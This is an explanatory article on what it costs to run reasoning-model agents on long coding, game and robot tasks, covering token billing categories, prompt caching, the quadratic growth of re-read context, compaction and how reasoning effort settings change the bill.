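# The cost of running reasoning models on long agent tasks: tokens, usage quotas, and coding and robot sessions

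## How an agent session works and how it is billed

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate thinking before it answers. An agent is such a model with tools, so it can open files, run commands or search the web while working on a task. The model only turns text (and often images) into more text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the tools, assembles the model's input, carries out the actions the model requests and ends the run. The same arrangement can drive a robot. In *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (Yuan, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), language models use tools to move an arm and gripper, and the harness returns camera images and position errors after each movement.

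Companies that sell access to these models charge by the token, a unit of text or image data that in English is often a short word or part of a longer one. Customers pay for tokens even when a run fails. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the token usage of eight models on 500 real software issues with that of simpler coding work. Resolving an issue took on average about 3,500 times as many tokens as solving a single self-contained problem, and about 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code. The models all date from 2025 and the exact multiples depend on the tasks compared, but the gap is large enough to remain substantial even if those multiples are considerably off.

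People who pay for long agent tasks want to know what determines the bill, what limits their use if they have a flat subscription, and what would make long sessions cheap enough to be routine. All three answers depend on how an agent calls its model.

### One small task, turn by turn

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a small job through Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The user asks it to add an architecture diagram to README.md, the file that introduces a software project.

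The harness first builds the context, which is everything it sends to the model in one call. For Codex, this includes a system message from OpenAI, definitions of the available tools (a shell for running commands, a planning tool, web search), general working instructions, the permissions that apply on the computer, any standing instructions from the user, and the current folder. The user's request, which may be only one sentence, comes last, after a long text that the user mostly never sees.

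The model reads all this, reasons, and, instead of answering, requests a tool call to run the shell command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command and calls the model again. This second context contains the whole of the first, plus the model's reasoning (in encrypted form), the tool request and the text of the file. Codex treats each call as self-contained, so the model would lack anything the harness didn't resend. Writing the diagram into the file takes at least one more tool call. The loop ends when the model returns an ordinary message, with no tool request, saying that the diagram is in place.

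Each of these calls is a turn, and all the turns on one task make up a session. Bolin and other developers use "turn" more broadly, for everything between a user's message and the agent's final reply, so published turn counts may use either meaning. The README job might take three or four turns, but Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it replies. The model's context window limits the total number of input and output tokens in a single call.

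### Reasoning tokens and reasoning effort

The model writes reasoning tokens before it requests a tool or gives its answer. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, a response may contain from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. The customer can't read them through the API, but they take up room in the context window and OpenAI bills them as output. For example, 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer count as about 3,300 output tokens, according to an answer on OpenAI's developer forum (*How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*).

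The reasoning effort setting influences how much a model reasons. GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model whose prices appear below, has five levels, which are low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The level doesn't fix the number of tokens, and the model still uses fewer on an easy task than on a hard one at the same level. The maximum output length is a separate setting that imposes a hard cap. If the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, the response stops, and the customer pays for the input and the reasoning but receives no visible answer. OpenAI advises new users to leave at least 25,000 tokens of room.

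### The four billing categories

Output is the simplest category. It covers everything the model writes in a turn: reasoning, tool requests and visible text.

Input falls into three categories, because providers can avoid reading the same text twice. When a model processes a token it computes intermediate values, called keys and values, which later tokens refer back to. A provider can store these. If the next context begins with exactly the same tokens, the provider loads the stored values and computes only what is new. In the terms of a bill:

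- Fresh input is context that the provider processes from scratch and does not store.
- A cache write is context that the provider processes from scratch and stores for reuse.
- Cached input is context that the provider has already processed and stored, and bills at a large discount when the harness sends it again.

Each input token is billed at only one of these three rates. On OpenAI's recent models, a cache write costs 1.25 times the fresh rate, and according to OpenAI's caching guide, this charge replaces the fresh rate rather than adding to it. With cached input at a tenth of the fresh rate, caching saves money after a single reuse, because writing a passage to the cache and reusing it once costs 1.35 times its fresh price, compared with 2 times for processing it twice without caching.

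By default, OpenAI caches an agent's context up to the end of the latest user message or tool result. It therefore normally bills the new input at each turn, which consists of the last tool result and the model's output from the previous turn, as a cache write. Hardly any input in a typical agent session is billed at the fresh rate, which is the "input price" that headlines quote.

The discount requires an exact match with the stored context from the first token onward, so a change near the top removes the discount for everything after it. Bolin describes a bug in which Codex listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order, which broke the match. Stored context also expires. OpenAI guarantees it for 30 minutes by default, and if a person takes longer to reply, the session's whole history may be billed at the write rate again.

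### What one turn costs

The standard prices in the table come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page and were unchanged in late November 2026. The last two columns show the cost of one turn from the middle of a coding session, with 40,000 tokens of history, 2,000 tokens of new material, and 1,500 tokens of output, mostly reasoning. These token counts are invented for illustration.

| Category | Price per million tokens | Price when input exceeds 272,000 tokens | Tokens in this turn | Cost of this turn |
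| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Fresh input | $10.00 | $20.00 | 0 | $0.000 |
| Cache write | $12.50 | $25.00 | 2,000 | $0.025 |
| Cached input | $1.00 | $2.00 | 40,000 | $0.040 |
| Output | $50.00 | $75.00 | 1,500 | $0.075 |
| Total | | | 43,500 | $0.140 |

Fourteen cents, then. Without caching, the same turn would cost about 50 cents, since all 42,000 input tokens would pay $10 per million.

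Output makes up 3% of the tokens in this turn but more than half of the cost. If the other numbers stay the same, input costs more than output once the history passes 50,000 tokens, and the history keeps growing for as long as the session runs. This is consistent with Bai and colleagues' finding that input dominates the cost of agentic coding, even with caching.

Once a request exceeds 272,000 input tokens, the surcharge in the third column applies to the whole request, including the part below the threshold. A turn with 270,000 tokens of cached history, plus the same 2,000 new input tokens and 1,500 output tokens, costs $0.37. One more input token raises the cost to about $0.70.

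Prices like these change quickly. On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which its price page lists at $8 for fresh input, $10 for a cache write, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, points out that input and output are priced at 80% of the old rate, while the price of cached input fell much further, and calls this great news for long agent sessions. The example turn would cost 9.6 cents on the new model, 31% less than before, and the saving grows as the history gets longer.

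Some tools have their own charges. A web search through OpenAI costs one cent, plus the cost of the tokens in the text it returns.

### Why output costs the most per token

GPT-6 Astra's output costs five times as much as its fresh input because of how graphics processors (GPUs) handle each. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes two phases. In the first, prefill, the model processes all the input tokens in parallel, which keeps the GPU's arithmetic units fully busy. In the second, decode, it produces output one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. The GPU then spends most of its time loading the model's weights and stored values from memory, which leaves its arithmetic units largely idle.

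Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, puts this into a formula. For the simplest case, one GPU serving short contexts, producing one token takes

$$\text{GPU-seconds per token} = \max\left(\frac{p \cdot N}{b \cdot B},\ \frac{2N}{C}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in the model, $p$ the bytes each one occupies, $B$ the bytes per second that the GPU can read from memory, $C$ the arithmetic operations it can do per second, and $b$ the number of requests it serves together, known as the batch. The left-hand term is the time to fetch the weights, divided among everyone in the batch. The right-hand term is the arithmetic, and no amount of sharing reduces it. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each occupies 140 gigabytes. To write one token for one user, the hardware has to read all 140; to read a prompt of several thousand tokens, it can use the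 same fetch for all of them.

Serving many users at once narrows the gap but can't close it. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains that the users in a batch share the fetch of the weights, but the GPU must read each user's stored keys and values separately. That reading grows with the length of the context, so an agent deep into a session requires a lot of it.

Erdil calculates that when a provider spreads a model over many GPUs to make it write as fast as possible, each output token costs about three times as much as the arithmetic alone. The cost of processing input stays fairly close to that of the arithmetic, so an output-to-input price ratio of around three would be unsurprising at that speed. On small local devices, *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) finds that each additional output token takes at least ten times as long as each additional input token.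 OpenAI's price ratio of five falls between the two, which is plausible, but this doesn't show that OpenAI bases its prices on processing costs.

### What the customer pays and what serving costs

The main cost of serving a model is the number of GPU-seconds used multiplied by the provider's cost per GPU-second. The difference between this cost and the price per token depends on competition. Erdil compared the two for Llama 3, a pair of Meta models that anyone may host and that several companies were selling in 2024. Assuming GPU rental at $2 an hour, he found that the sellers' markups over rental appeared to be less than a factor of two.

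No such check exists for GPT-6 Astra, because outsiders know neither its size nor how OpenAI serves it. OpenAI's October 2026 price page lists the model's output at $25, $50, $100 and $300 per million tokens, depending on how the customer wants the request processed. Part of that spread probably reflects differences in serving cost. Faster responses call for smaller batches, and in Erdil's formula a smaller $b$ means more GPU time per token, while customers who can wait let the provider fill idle hardware. But nobody can infer the serving cost from the price, and a price cut may come from cheaper serving, a thinner margin or both.

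All the prices so far are for metered billing, in which the customer pays for each token and no fixed fee covers usage. Many people instead use the same models through a subscription. At launch, OpenAI included GPT-6 Astra in the existing allowances of its ChatGPT plans and offered credits to anyone who wanted more. Such an allowance is a quota, which limits how much a subscriber may use in a given period. A long session uses the same number of tokens either way, but it increases the metered customer's bill, while the subscriber pays nothing extra and reaches the limit sooner.

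Token counts matter even to people who never see a price per token. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises that the new models need fewer output tokens, "so you can get more done within your usage limits." Usage limits and per-token billing are also becoming more alike. An OpenAI help page lists token rates for ChatGPT that replace an older charge per message, under which a one-line question and a long document counted the same.

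Metered customers face a different kind of limit. OpenAI caps how many tokens they can send per minute, from 1 million on GPT-6 Astra's lowest tier to 40 million on its highest. Cached input is discounted but still counts towards the cap. This rate limit slows down a large group of agents, but a customer willing to wait and pay can still run as many sessions as they like.

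## Why cost grows with the length of a session

If an agent opens a long file on turn 3, the customer pays for that file again on every later turn, even if the agent has finished with it by turn 6. A long session therefore costs more per turn than a short one, even if the agent does the same amount of new work each turn.

### The growth is quadratic

Suppose the first context holds $S$ tokens and each turn adds $k$ more, which are the model's own output plus whatever the tool returned. The input at turn $t$ is then $S + k(t-1)$ tokens. Over $n$ turns the model reads

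$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(S + k(t-1)\bigr) = nS + \frac{k\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens of input. The first term grows in proportion to the number of turns and the second with its square. In a long session the second term dominates, and doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the input.

If a session starts with $S$ = 20,000 tokens of context and each turn adds $k$ = 2,000 (500 of output and 1,500 of tool results), the model reads 3.45 million tokens in total over 50 turns and 11.9 million over 100. The context at the hundredth turn is only 218,000 tokens long, so the model reads each token in it about 55 times on average.

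These values are in a realistic range. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 11,400 tokens of instructions and tool definitions in Codex and 12,800 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, before the user adds anything. According to *TokTier* (2026), the median turn in TraceLab, a public collection of real coding sessions, carries 126,180 tokens of cached input and adds 857. The example's 2,000 added tokens are above that median, but additions vary a lot, and a single large file can add more tokens than dozens of ordinary turns.

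The table uses OpenAI's rates for GPT-6 Astra to calculate the example's cost. With caching, the provider bills each input token as a cache write the first time and as cached input on every later turn.

| Turns | Input tokens | Total without caching | Cached input | Cache writes | Output | Total with caching |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 10 | 0.29M | $3.15 | $0.25 | $0.48 | $0.25 | $0.98 |
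| 50 | 3.45M | $35.75 | $3.33 | $1.48 | $1.25 | $6.06 |
| 100 | 11.90M | $121.50 | $11.68 | $2.73 | $2.50 | $16.91 |
| 200 | 43.80M | $696.49 | $68.49 | $7.05 | $5.91 | $81.46 |

The last row includes the surcharge on requests above 272,000 input tokens, a length this session reaches at turn 128. Without the surcharge, 200 turns with caching would cost about $54.

The total price of a token depends on when it enters the session. If the model writes a token at turn 10 of 100, the customer pays $50 per million tokens for the output, $12.50 per million to cache it at turn 11, and $1 per million at each of the 89 turns after that. The total is about $150 per million, three times the listed price of output. A token written at turn 95 costs less than half as much. These figures assume that the harness keeps the model's reasoning in the context, as Codex does.

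### What caching saves

In the example, caching cuts the bill by 83% at fifty turns and 86% at a hundred. The cost still grows quadratically with the number of turns, because each turn includes the whole history, even though it is billed at a tenth of the usual price.

*TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) ran 600 published coding sessions through a simulated cache and found that 98.6% of input tokens would come from the cache. Pricing all the input at the full rate would overstate the cost about sevenfold, close to the gap in the hundred-turn row above. But the simulation assumes near-ideal caching. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured real bills over 500 agent sessions on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that caching reduced them by between 41% and 80%.

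One reason savings are lower is that software easily breaks the exact match the discount depends on. In *Silent and Costly*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 120 caching defects that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agents. In one, the harness put the current time at the top of its instructions, so no two contexts began the same way. In another, a component reassembled the instructions at every turn, which raised the cost by roughly 75%. 108 of the defects produced no error. The agent kept working correctly, and the only symptoms were a bigger bill and slower responses.

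Some agents, such as deep-research tools, restructure or reorder their context at each turn by design. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that cache reuse falls to 1% or lower in these applications. Caching can then cost more than not caching. If the match failed at the first token on every turn and the provider still billed every context as a cache write, the hundred-turn example would cost about $151, compared with $121.50 at the fresh rate.

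Cached prompts also expire. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* gives a default lifetime of five minutes for customers on metered billing, and one hour for the main conversation of subscribers who are within their plan's allowance. Each request that uses the cache resets the timer. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the timer starts when the request starts, so a response that takes four minutes leaves only about one minute to send the next request. A long stretch of reasoning or a slow test suite can use up the five minutes even if the user never takes a break.

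A cache expiry costs more the later it happens in a session. At turn 100 of the example, the model normally reads 216,000 cached tokens and the turn costs $0.27. If the cache has expired, the provider has to process and store those tokens again, and the turn costs $2.75.

Metered customers can pay for the longer cache lifetime. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists a one-hour cache write at twice the fresh input rate and a five-minute write at 1.25 times that rate. In the hundred-turn example on Claude Opus 5.5, using the one-hour cache throughout adds about as much to the bill as one cache expiry at 136,000 tokens. The extra charge is therefore worth paying if the agent takes one long pause late in the session, but not if it runs without stopping.

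Switching models mid-session also means starting with an empty cache, and so does changing the reasoning effort on most Claude models. The next turn may therefore cost more with a cheaper model than with the current one.

### Compaction and trimming

Caching makes re-reading the history cheaper, and compaction shortens the history by replacing old context with a summary. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) points out that if a harness could hold the context at a fixed size of $W$ tokens, $n$ turns would read $nW$ tokens. The cost would then grow linearly with the number of turns. In practice, the context grows, shrinks at each compaction, and grows again.

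Claude Code summarises a session's context in two steps. It first sends the model the context with an instruction at the end to summarise it. Because the beginning of that request matches the cache, the model reads the history at the discounted rate, and most of the time is spent writing the summary. The next turn starts from the original instructions plus the summary, which is new text and has to be written to the cache.

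Suppose the history in the hundred-turn example is compacted once, after turn 50, and a 5,000-token summary replaces everything except the initial 20,000 tokens. The compaction costs about $0.39. The whole session costs $12.58 instead of $16.91, a saving of 26%. If the user compacts after a break long enough for the cache to expire, the summary request has to process the full history again, which adds $1.36.

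If the summary omits something the agent needs later, the agent has to open the file again or repeat the test, and each extra turn costs money. In this example, about 22 extra turns would use up the saving. How often the agent has to repeat work depends on the task and the quality of the summary, so no formula can predict it.

Much of the tool output does seem to be discardable. Park and colleagues checked which lines of each tool result an agent later referred to in benchmark runs. They found that it used only 27% of the tokens on average, and no part of 36% of the tool results. But a harness has to remove text before it is clear what the agent will need.

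A harness can also delete individual items, such as an old test log, instead of summarising everything. But for one turn, the provider then bills everything after the deletion at the cache-write rate, which on GPT-6 Astra is $12.50 per million tokens instead of $1 for cached reads. At these prices, a harness that deletes $x$ tokens with $y$ tokens after them needs $11.5\,y/x$ turns to recover the extra cost. For example, deleting a 10,000-token log followed by 40,000 tokens takes 46 turns to pay off.

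*An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) points out that when a tool compresses an agent's history, each token it removes saves only the lower cached price, not the fresh one. Kumar describes this effect in AgentDiet, a system that uses a language model to shorten tool results. AgentDiet removed 40% to 60% of input tokens but saved only 21% to 36% of the cost, even though it edited only recent context to keep most of the cache. In one of its experiments, simply deleting the tool results reduced the cost to 65.5% of the original, with a 58% pass rate. The best model-written reductions brought it to 65.2%, with a 60% pass rate.

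### Where the tokens go in a coding session

The study by Bai and colleagues can be used to check whether re-reading accounts for most of the cost. Its 500 issues come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark with tests that show whether a fix works. Eight models attempted each issue four times, for a total of 16,000 runs. All runs used OpenHands, an open-source harness that carries the full history forward unchanged, as the formula above assumes.

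Bai and colleagues used simpler coding work for comparison. It builds up far less context, and they attribute the gap in token usage mainly to "the exponential growth of input tokens". But each turn adds to the context rather than multiplying it by a constant factor, so the growth isn't exponential. If the 20,000-token context in the example grew by 10% at every turn, it would reach about 250 million tokens by turn 100. With 2,000 tokens added per turn, it reaches 218,000.

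A cost analysis of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, divided its runs into five phases. Setup, in which the agent plans and reproduces the bug, took 10% of turns. Exploring the code took 30%, fixing it 34%, validating the fix 17% and closing out the task 10%. Cached input was the largest category in every phase, in both tokens and dollars.

Bai and colleagues trace the cost of each turn in a 31-turn session on an issue in the astronomy library Astropy. The cost of cached input rises steadily, while the total jumps up and down. The expensive turns are those that bring in something new, for example when the agent opens a test file, runs the tests or writes a script. These spikes are easier to notice, but cached input costs more in total over a typical session.

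Bai and colleagues say that cached input dominates the cost even though output costs roughly 80 times as much per token. For Sonnet 4.5, the model in question, the ratio is 50, since Anthropic lists output at $15 per million tokens and cached input at $0.30. The figure of 80 matches GPT-5, whose prices of $10 and $0.125 appear in the paper's appendix. A formula there also charges GPT-5's cached input at a fifth of the input price, when the quoted price is a tenth, which would overstate that part of GPT-5's bill. Neither error overturns the result for Sonnet 4.5, but the correct ratio matters for the comparison that follows.

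### Why another study found that output costs more

In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) found a different result in 2,700 runs of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on five tasks from the same benchmark. Output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. Cached input made up about 94% of the tokens and 35% of the cost, and fresh input accounted for 13% of the cost.

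Different prices would be the obvious explanation, but Kimi charges $3 for fresh input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output, exactly the same as Sonnet 4.5. The sessions themselves must have differed. If a session reads $R$ cached tokens and writes $O$ output tokens, at prices $p_r$ and $p_o$, then

$$\frac{\text{cost of cached input}}{\text{cost of output}} = \frac{R/O}{p_o/p_r}$$

For both models, an output token costs 50 times as much as a cached input token. Smékal's runs read about 35 cached tokens for each output token, so output cost more in total than cached input. In the Sonnet 4.5 runs, cached input cost more, so the model must have read more than 50 cached tokens for each output token.

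$R/O$ is roughly the average length of the context divided by the average output per turn. Smékal's sessions started with about 1,100 tokens of standing instructions and a task description that was usually under 1,000 tokens, and the median session on each task took 12 to 38 turns. Bai and colleagues' example session took about as many turns, so the number of turns may not be the main difference. OpenHands may have started with a larger context or returned longer tool results, and Kimi K3 may have reasoned more at each turn. Neither study varied these factors separately, so how much each contributed is unclear.

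Smékal reports that 96.3% of input came from the cache, a share known as the cache hit rate. A lower rate would also have shifted the cost towards input. With the same tokens and a hit rate of 80%, fresh input would make up 48% of the bill and output 33%. But a low hit rate can't explain Bai and colleagues' results, because it would increase spending on fresh input, and their largest cost was cached input.

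Within a single dataset, cached input makes up a larger share of the cost as sessions get longer, as the formula predicts. Park and colleagues analysed benchmark runs and real use separately. Between the shortest and longest sessions, cached input rose from 13% to 53% of the cost in benchmark runs and from 30% to 73% in real use. exe.dev's *expensively quadratic* breaks down one ordinary coding conversation that cost $12.93. Cached input reached half of the cumulative cost at 27,500 tokens and 87% by the end.

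This makes Smékal's result a poor guide to everyday use, where sessions run longer than on benchmarks. The benchmark runs that Park and colleagues collected averaged between 8 and 72 turns, depending on the task set and model, while the two collections of real sessions averaged 84 and 87. In the 23 recorded sessions analyzed in *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), agents read about 260 cached tokens for every token they wrote. If an output token were priced at 50 times a cached input token, cached input in those sessions would cost about five times as much as output.

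Recent price cuts have reduced cached input's share of the cost. Output costs 100 times as much as cached input on GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and 200 times as much on Claude Fable 5.2. At Fable's ratio, the same 260 cached input tokens would cost only 1.3 times as much as one output token. The hundred-turn example would cost $8.85 on GPT-6.2 Astra, and cached input would make up 53% of that, down from 69% on its predecessor.

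### What this means for saving money

When output is half the bill, as in Smékal's runs, the model's reasoning is the first place to look for savings. Fresh and cached input together still made up 49%, so Smékal understates the value of trimming the context by saying it addresses only a small fraction of spending. Longer sessions give a much stronger reason to shorten the context. Halving the length of tool results in the hundred-turn example would cut the session's cost by 27%. For a robot, the equivalent would be to stop resending old camera images.

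Reducing the number of turns lowers the cost in both cases. Suppose the agent in the example did the same work in fifty turns instead of a hundred, with twice as much output and twice as many tool results in each. The total output and new input would stay the same, but the session would cost $10.88 instead of $16.91 because the model would reread the history half as often. Park and colleagues see the same effect in their data, where sessions with more tool calls cost between 1.6 and 26 times as much as sessions with fewer calls and similar context sizes.

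In Kumar's 600 sessions, the number of turns accounts for 84% of the variance in the logarithm of cost, and the average size of a tool result accounts for 4%. Turns and cost are partly linked by definition, since the cost is a sum over turns. The data are also observational, and Kumar did not test whether the agents could have solved the same tasks in fewer turns.

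## How reasoning effort changes the bill

A model that thinks harder at each turn may finish a task in fewer turns. But the customer also pays for the extra thinking, so increasing the reasoning effort can raise or lower the cost of a session.

### Cost per turn and number of turns

The cost of a session can be written as

$$C = n \times c$$

where $n$ is the number of turns and $c$ the average cost of one turn. Higher effort usually raises $c$. The model writes more reasoning tokens, and if the harness keeps them in the context, they make every later turn more expensive as well.

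The effect on $n$ is harder to guess. A model that plans more carefully may avoid a wrong edit and the five turns it would take to undo it. But it may also run extra tests, or keep working on a problem it would have abandoned at a lower setting.

The hundred-turn session in the previous section produced 500 tokens of output per turn and cost $16.91 on GPT-6 Astra. If higher effort doubles the output to 1,000 tokens per turn and nothing else changes, the session costs $22.45, or 33% more. If the extra thinking also cuts the session to 83 turns, the two effects cancel out, and at 70 turns the bill falls to $13.15. A 17% cut in turns offsets the doubled output per turn because most of the cost of a long session comes from rereading the history.

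### Effort in short coding sessions

Smékal's 2,700 coding runs mainly tested how the wording of a task affects spending, but they also varied the reasoning effort. Kimi K3 attempted five tasks, each described in twelve ways, at three effort levels (low, high and max), with fifteen runs of each combination. The descriptions ranged from a raw log of failing tests to a full specification, and one gave the solution. A run could take up to 120 turns and cost up to $4.

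According to Smékal, the geometric mean cost per run rose from $0.117 at low effort to $0.561 at max, a factor of 4.8. On individual tasks the factor ranged from 3.6 to 6.5. A geometric mean gives expensive runs less weight than an ordinary average does, so multiplying $0.561 by the number of planned runs will underestimate the total bill.

Higher effort doesn't seem to have saved turns here. The agents read about 25 cached tokens for every token they wrote at low effort, and about 38 at max effort. Writing more per turn would have lowered this ratio if the number of turns and the size of the tool results had stayed the same, so the sessions at max effort must have had more turns, longer tool results, or both.

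The extra 44 cents also bought very little. Four of the five tasks had solve rates of 98% or more across all effort levels, and the fifth had 86%. Kimi K3 could already fix these bugs with little reasoning, so the experiment measures the cost of extra effort well but is a poor test of its benefits.

The one clear exception was a bug in Astropy when the model received only the raw test log. It succeeded in 47% of runs at low effort and 99% at high and max effort.

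### Effort on a wider range of tasks

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, tests GPT-6 Astra at all five effort levels on nine evaluations, which include coding, office work, science and factual questions. In November 2026 it reported an average cost per task of $1.42 at low effort and $6.24 at max, 4.4 times as much. The company revises its index from time to time, so these costs are comparable only with others from the same version. The table shows the scores, tokens and times it reported later that month.

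| Effort | Index score | Output tokens for the whole index | Minutes per task |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Low | 43 | 10.3M | 3.1 |
| Medium (default) | 52 | 18.2M | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6M | 8.0 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3M | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3M | 19.2 |

Raising reasoning effort from low to medium adds nine points for 7.9 million extra output tokens, or about 0.9 million per point. Going from high to xhigh leaves the rounded score unchanged. Going from xhigh to max adds two points for 22 million extra tokens, or 11 million per point.

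Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, found the same diminishing returns when they ran 11 models at several thinking levels on 820 reasoning problems. Each problem was a single question and answer, so only the amount of thinking changed, not the number of turns. Even so, in several model families, the gap between the lowest and highest thinking levels was at least as large as the gap to the neighbouring family.

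At the top effort levels, though, more responses came back truncated or empty. This happened in 2.3% of cases for GPT-5.4 at xhigh, enough to bring its raw average below its average at high. Patel and colleagues treat these cases as missing data because they want to measure ability and the failures were caused by infrastructure. A customer may still have to pay for the tokens in a truncated response.

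Returns may diminish partly because a lot of late reasoning is repetition. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) examined each "Wait" that a small model wrote while solving one problem. The first time, the model caught a misreading of the question. More than a thousand tokens later, it wrote "Wait" again, questioned a step it had already confirmed, and used another 700 tokens on it.

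That is only one example, but Zeng and colleagues trained several small models to cut such passages. One eight-billion-parameter model went from 6,252 tokens per maths problem to 1,476, and its accuracy rose from 61.9% to 62.7%. Some of the other models lost a few points of accuracy. None of this was agent work, where rechecking a step might prevent a failed test run.

### When less reasoning costs more

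ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small, unfamiliar video games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs it, tested GPT-6 Astra at the five usual effort levels and with reasoning switched off, and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The tests used two harnesses, a minimal "Standard" one that treats all providers alike and a "Provider Adapter" that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing context.

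| Effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

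In the Standard harness, the model without reasoning cost nearly twice as much as the model at max effort and scored little more than half as high. ARC Prize reports this result without explaining it, but the benchmark's rules and the harness's design may explain it.

The model makes one move per turn, so every wasted move means another call. Wasted moves also lower the score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score for a completed level as

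$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{moves in the human baseline}}{\text{moves by the agent}}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above 1. The baseline is roughly what a typical first-time player needs. An agent that takes twice as many moves gets 25% for the level and pays for about twice as many turns. A low score and a high bill are therefore partly two measurements of the same thing, and a model that thinks before it moves can improve both.

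Each of those turns can also be very expensive. *When the harness decides success* (2026) ran another model in a close copy of the September version of the Standard harness. It reports that the harness sends back earlier screens and visible replies but not the model's reasoning, and drops the oldest turns once the context exceeds 175,000 characters. Each screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, so about forty screens reach that limit.

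Dropping the oldest turn changes the text near the start of the context, so the text after it no longer matches the cache and loses the caching discount. Nearly every character in these grids counts as one token on OpenAI's models. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, reading 175,000 cached tokens costs about $0.18, while processing and caching them again costs $2.19. Adding 5,000 reasoning tokens to a $2.19 turn costs another $0.25, which pays for itself if it reduces the number of moves by a tenth. ARC Prize gives only the total cost for each setting, so how often a turn cost this much is a guess.

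The Provider Adapter gives a cleaner comparison. It keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn and uses compaction instead of dropping old turns. The cost fell at every step up in effort, by 26% in total. Every setting scored at least 96.7%, so unfinished games can't explain much of the difference. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so any single step could be luck. But if effort made no difference, six runs would fall in this order only once in 720 times.

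The choice of harness affected the cost more than the choice of effort. With reasoning switched off, moving from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter cut the cost by 53%. The model had no reasoning to carry over, so the saving probably came from compaction.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Bigio and Sanders, 2026) had already described the same problem with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to work out each game afresh at every move because the harness discarded its reasoning. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in a test that uses its own features, but ARC Prize's later runs also found token savings. GPT-6 Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter on the games it solved in both harnesses.

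Low effort in the Standard harness doesn't fit the pattern in the table. It scored only half as well as no reasoning, and it was cheaper than medium. The cost may be lower because the benchmark stops an agent that uses too many moves on one level, which avoids the cost of later levels. The score may be lower because the harness keeps the model's visible replies but discards its reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the model has to do any working in its reply, while at low effort some of that working moves into the reasoning and is lost. Nobody has tested either explanation, and with one run per setting, the result may also be partly due to chance.

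ARC-AGI-3 and Smékal's coding tasks give opposite results, probably largely because the tasks differ in difficulty. Kimi K3 solved most of the coding tasks at low effort in short sessions, so extra thinking had few wasted turns to remove. In ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, an agent that doesn't think has to learn by trial and error, and each try takes a turn. In real coding work, a routine fix is more like Smékal's tasks, while a long hunt for an obscure bug may be more like the games.

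### The same label can buy different amounts of reasoning

Customers comparing effort levels may not know which level they bought, because many requests don't set one and the provider then applies a default. On GPT-6 Astra the default is medium. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, checked seven other models in July 2026. The three versions of GPT-5.6 also defaulted to medium, while Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 defaulted to high. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no effort setting.

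Anthropic also treats effort and thinking as separate settings. According to the documentation Moon collected, a request to Opus 4.8 that specified neither ran at high effort with thinking off, while the same request to Sonnet 5 let the model adjust how much thinking it did. A developer who sets neither and switches between these models may change the amount of reasoning unintentionally.

Moon then had Sonnet 5 answer 30 competition maths problems five times each with the effort set explicitly to high, and five times each with the setting left out. The documented default for Sonnet 5 is high, so both groups had the same documented effort. Calls with the explicit setting still cost 15% more on average ($0.080 versus $0.070), but this difference doesn't show what higher effort costs.

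The median costs were nearly the same, at 4.2 and 4.1 cents per call. The gap in the averages came from a minority of expensive calls. On one problem, for example, calls with the explicit setting produced several wrong answers that cost almost nothing and one correct answer that cost 39 cents. That one call, out of 150, accounts for about a quarter of the difference. Moon also ran the explicit call first in every pair, so a change in the service during the session could have affected the two groups differently. Accuracy was about the same, with 139 correct answers against 137.

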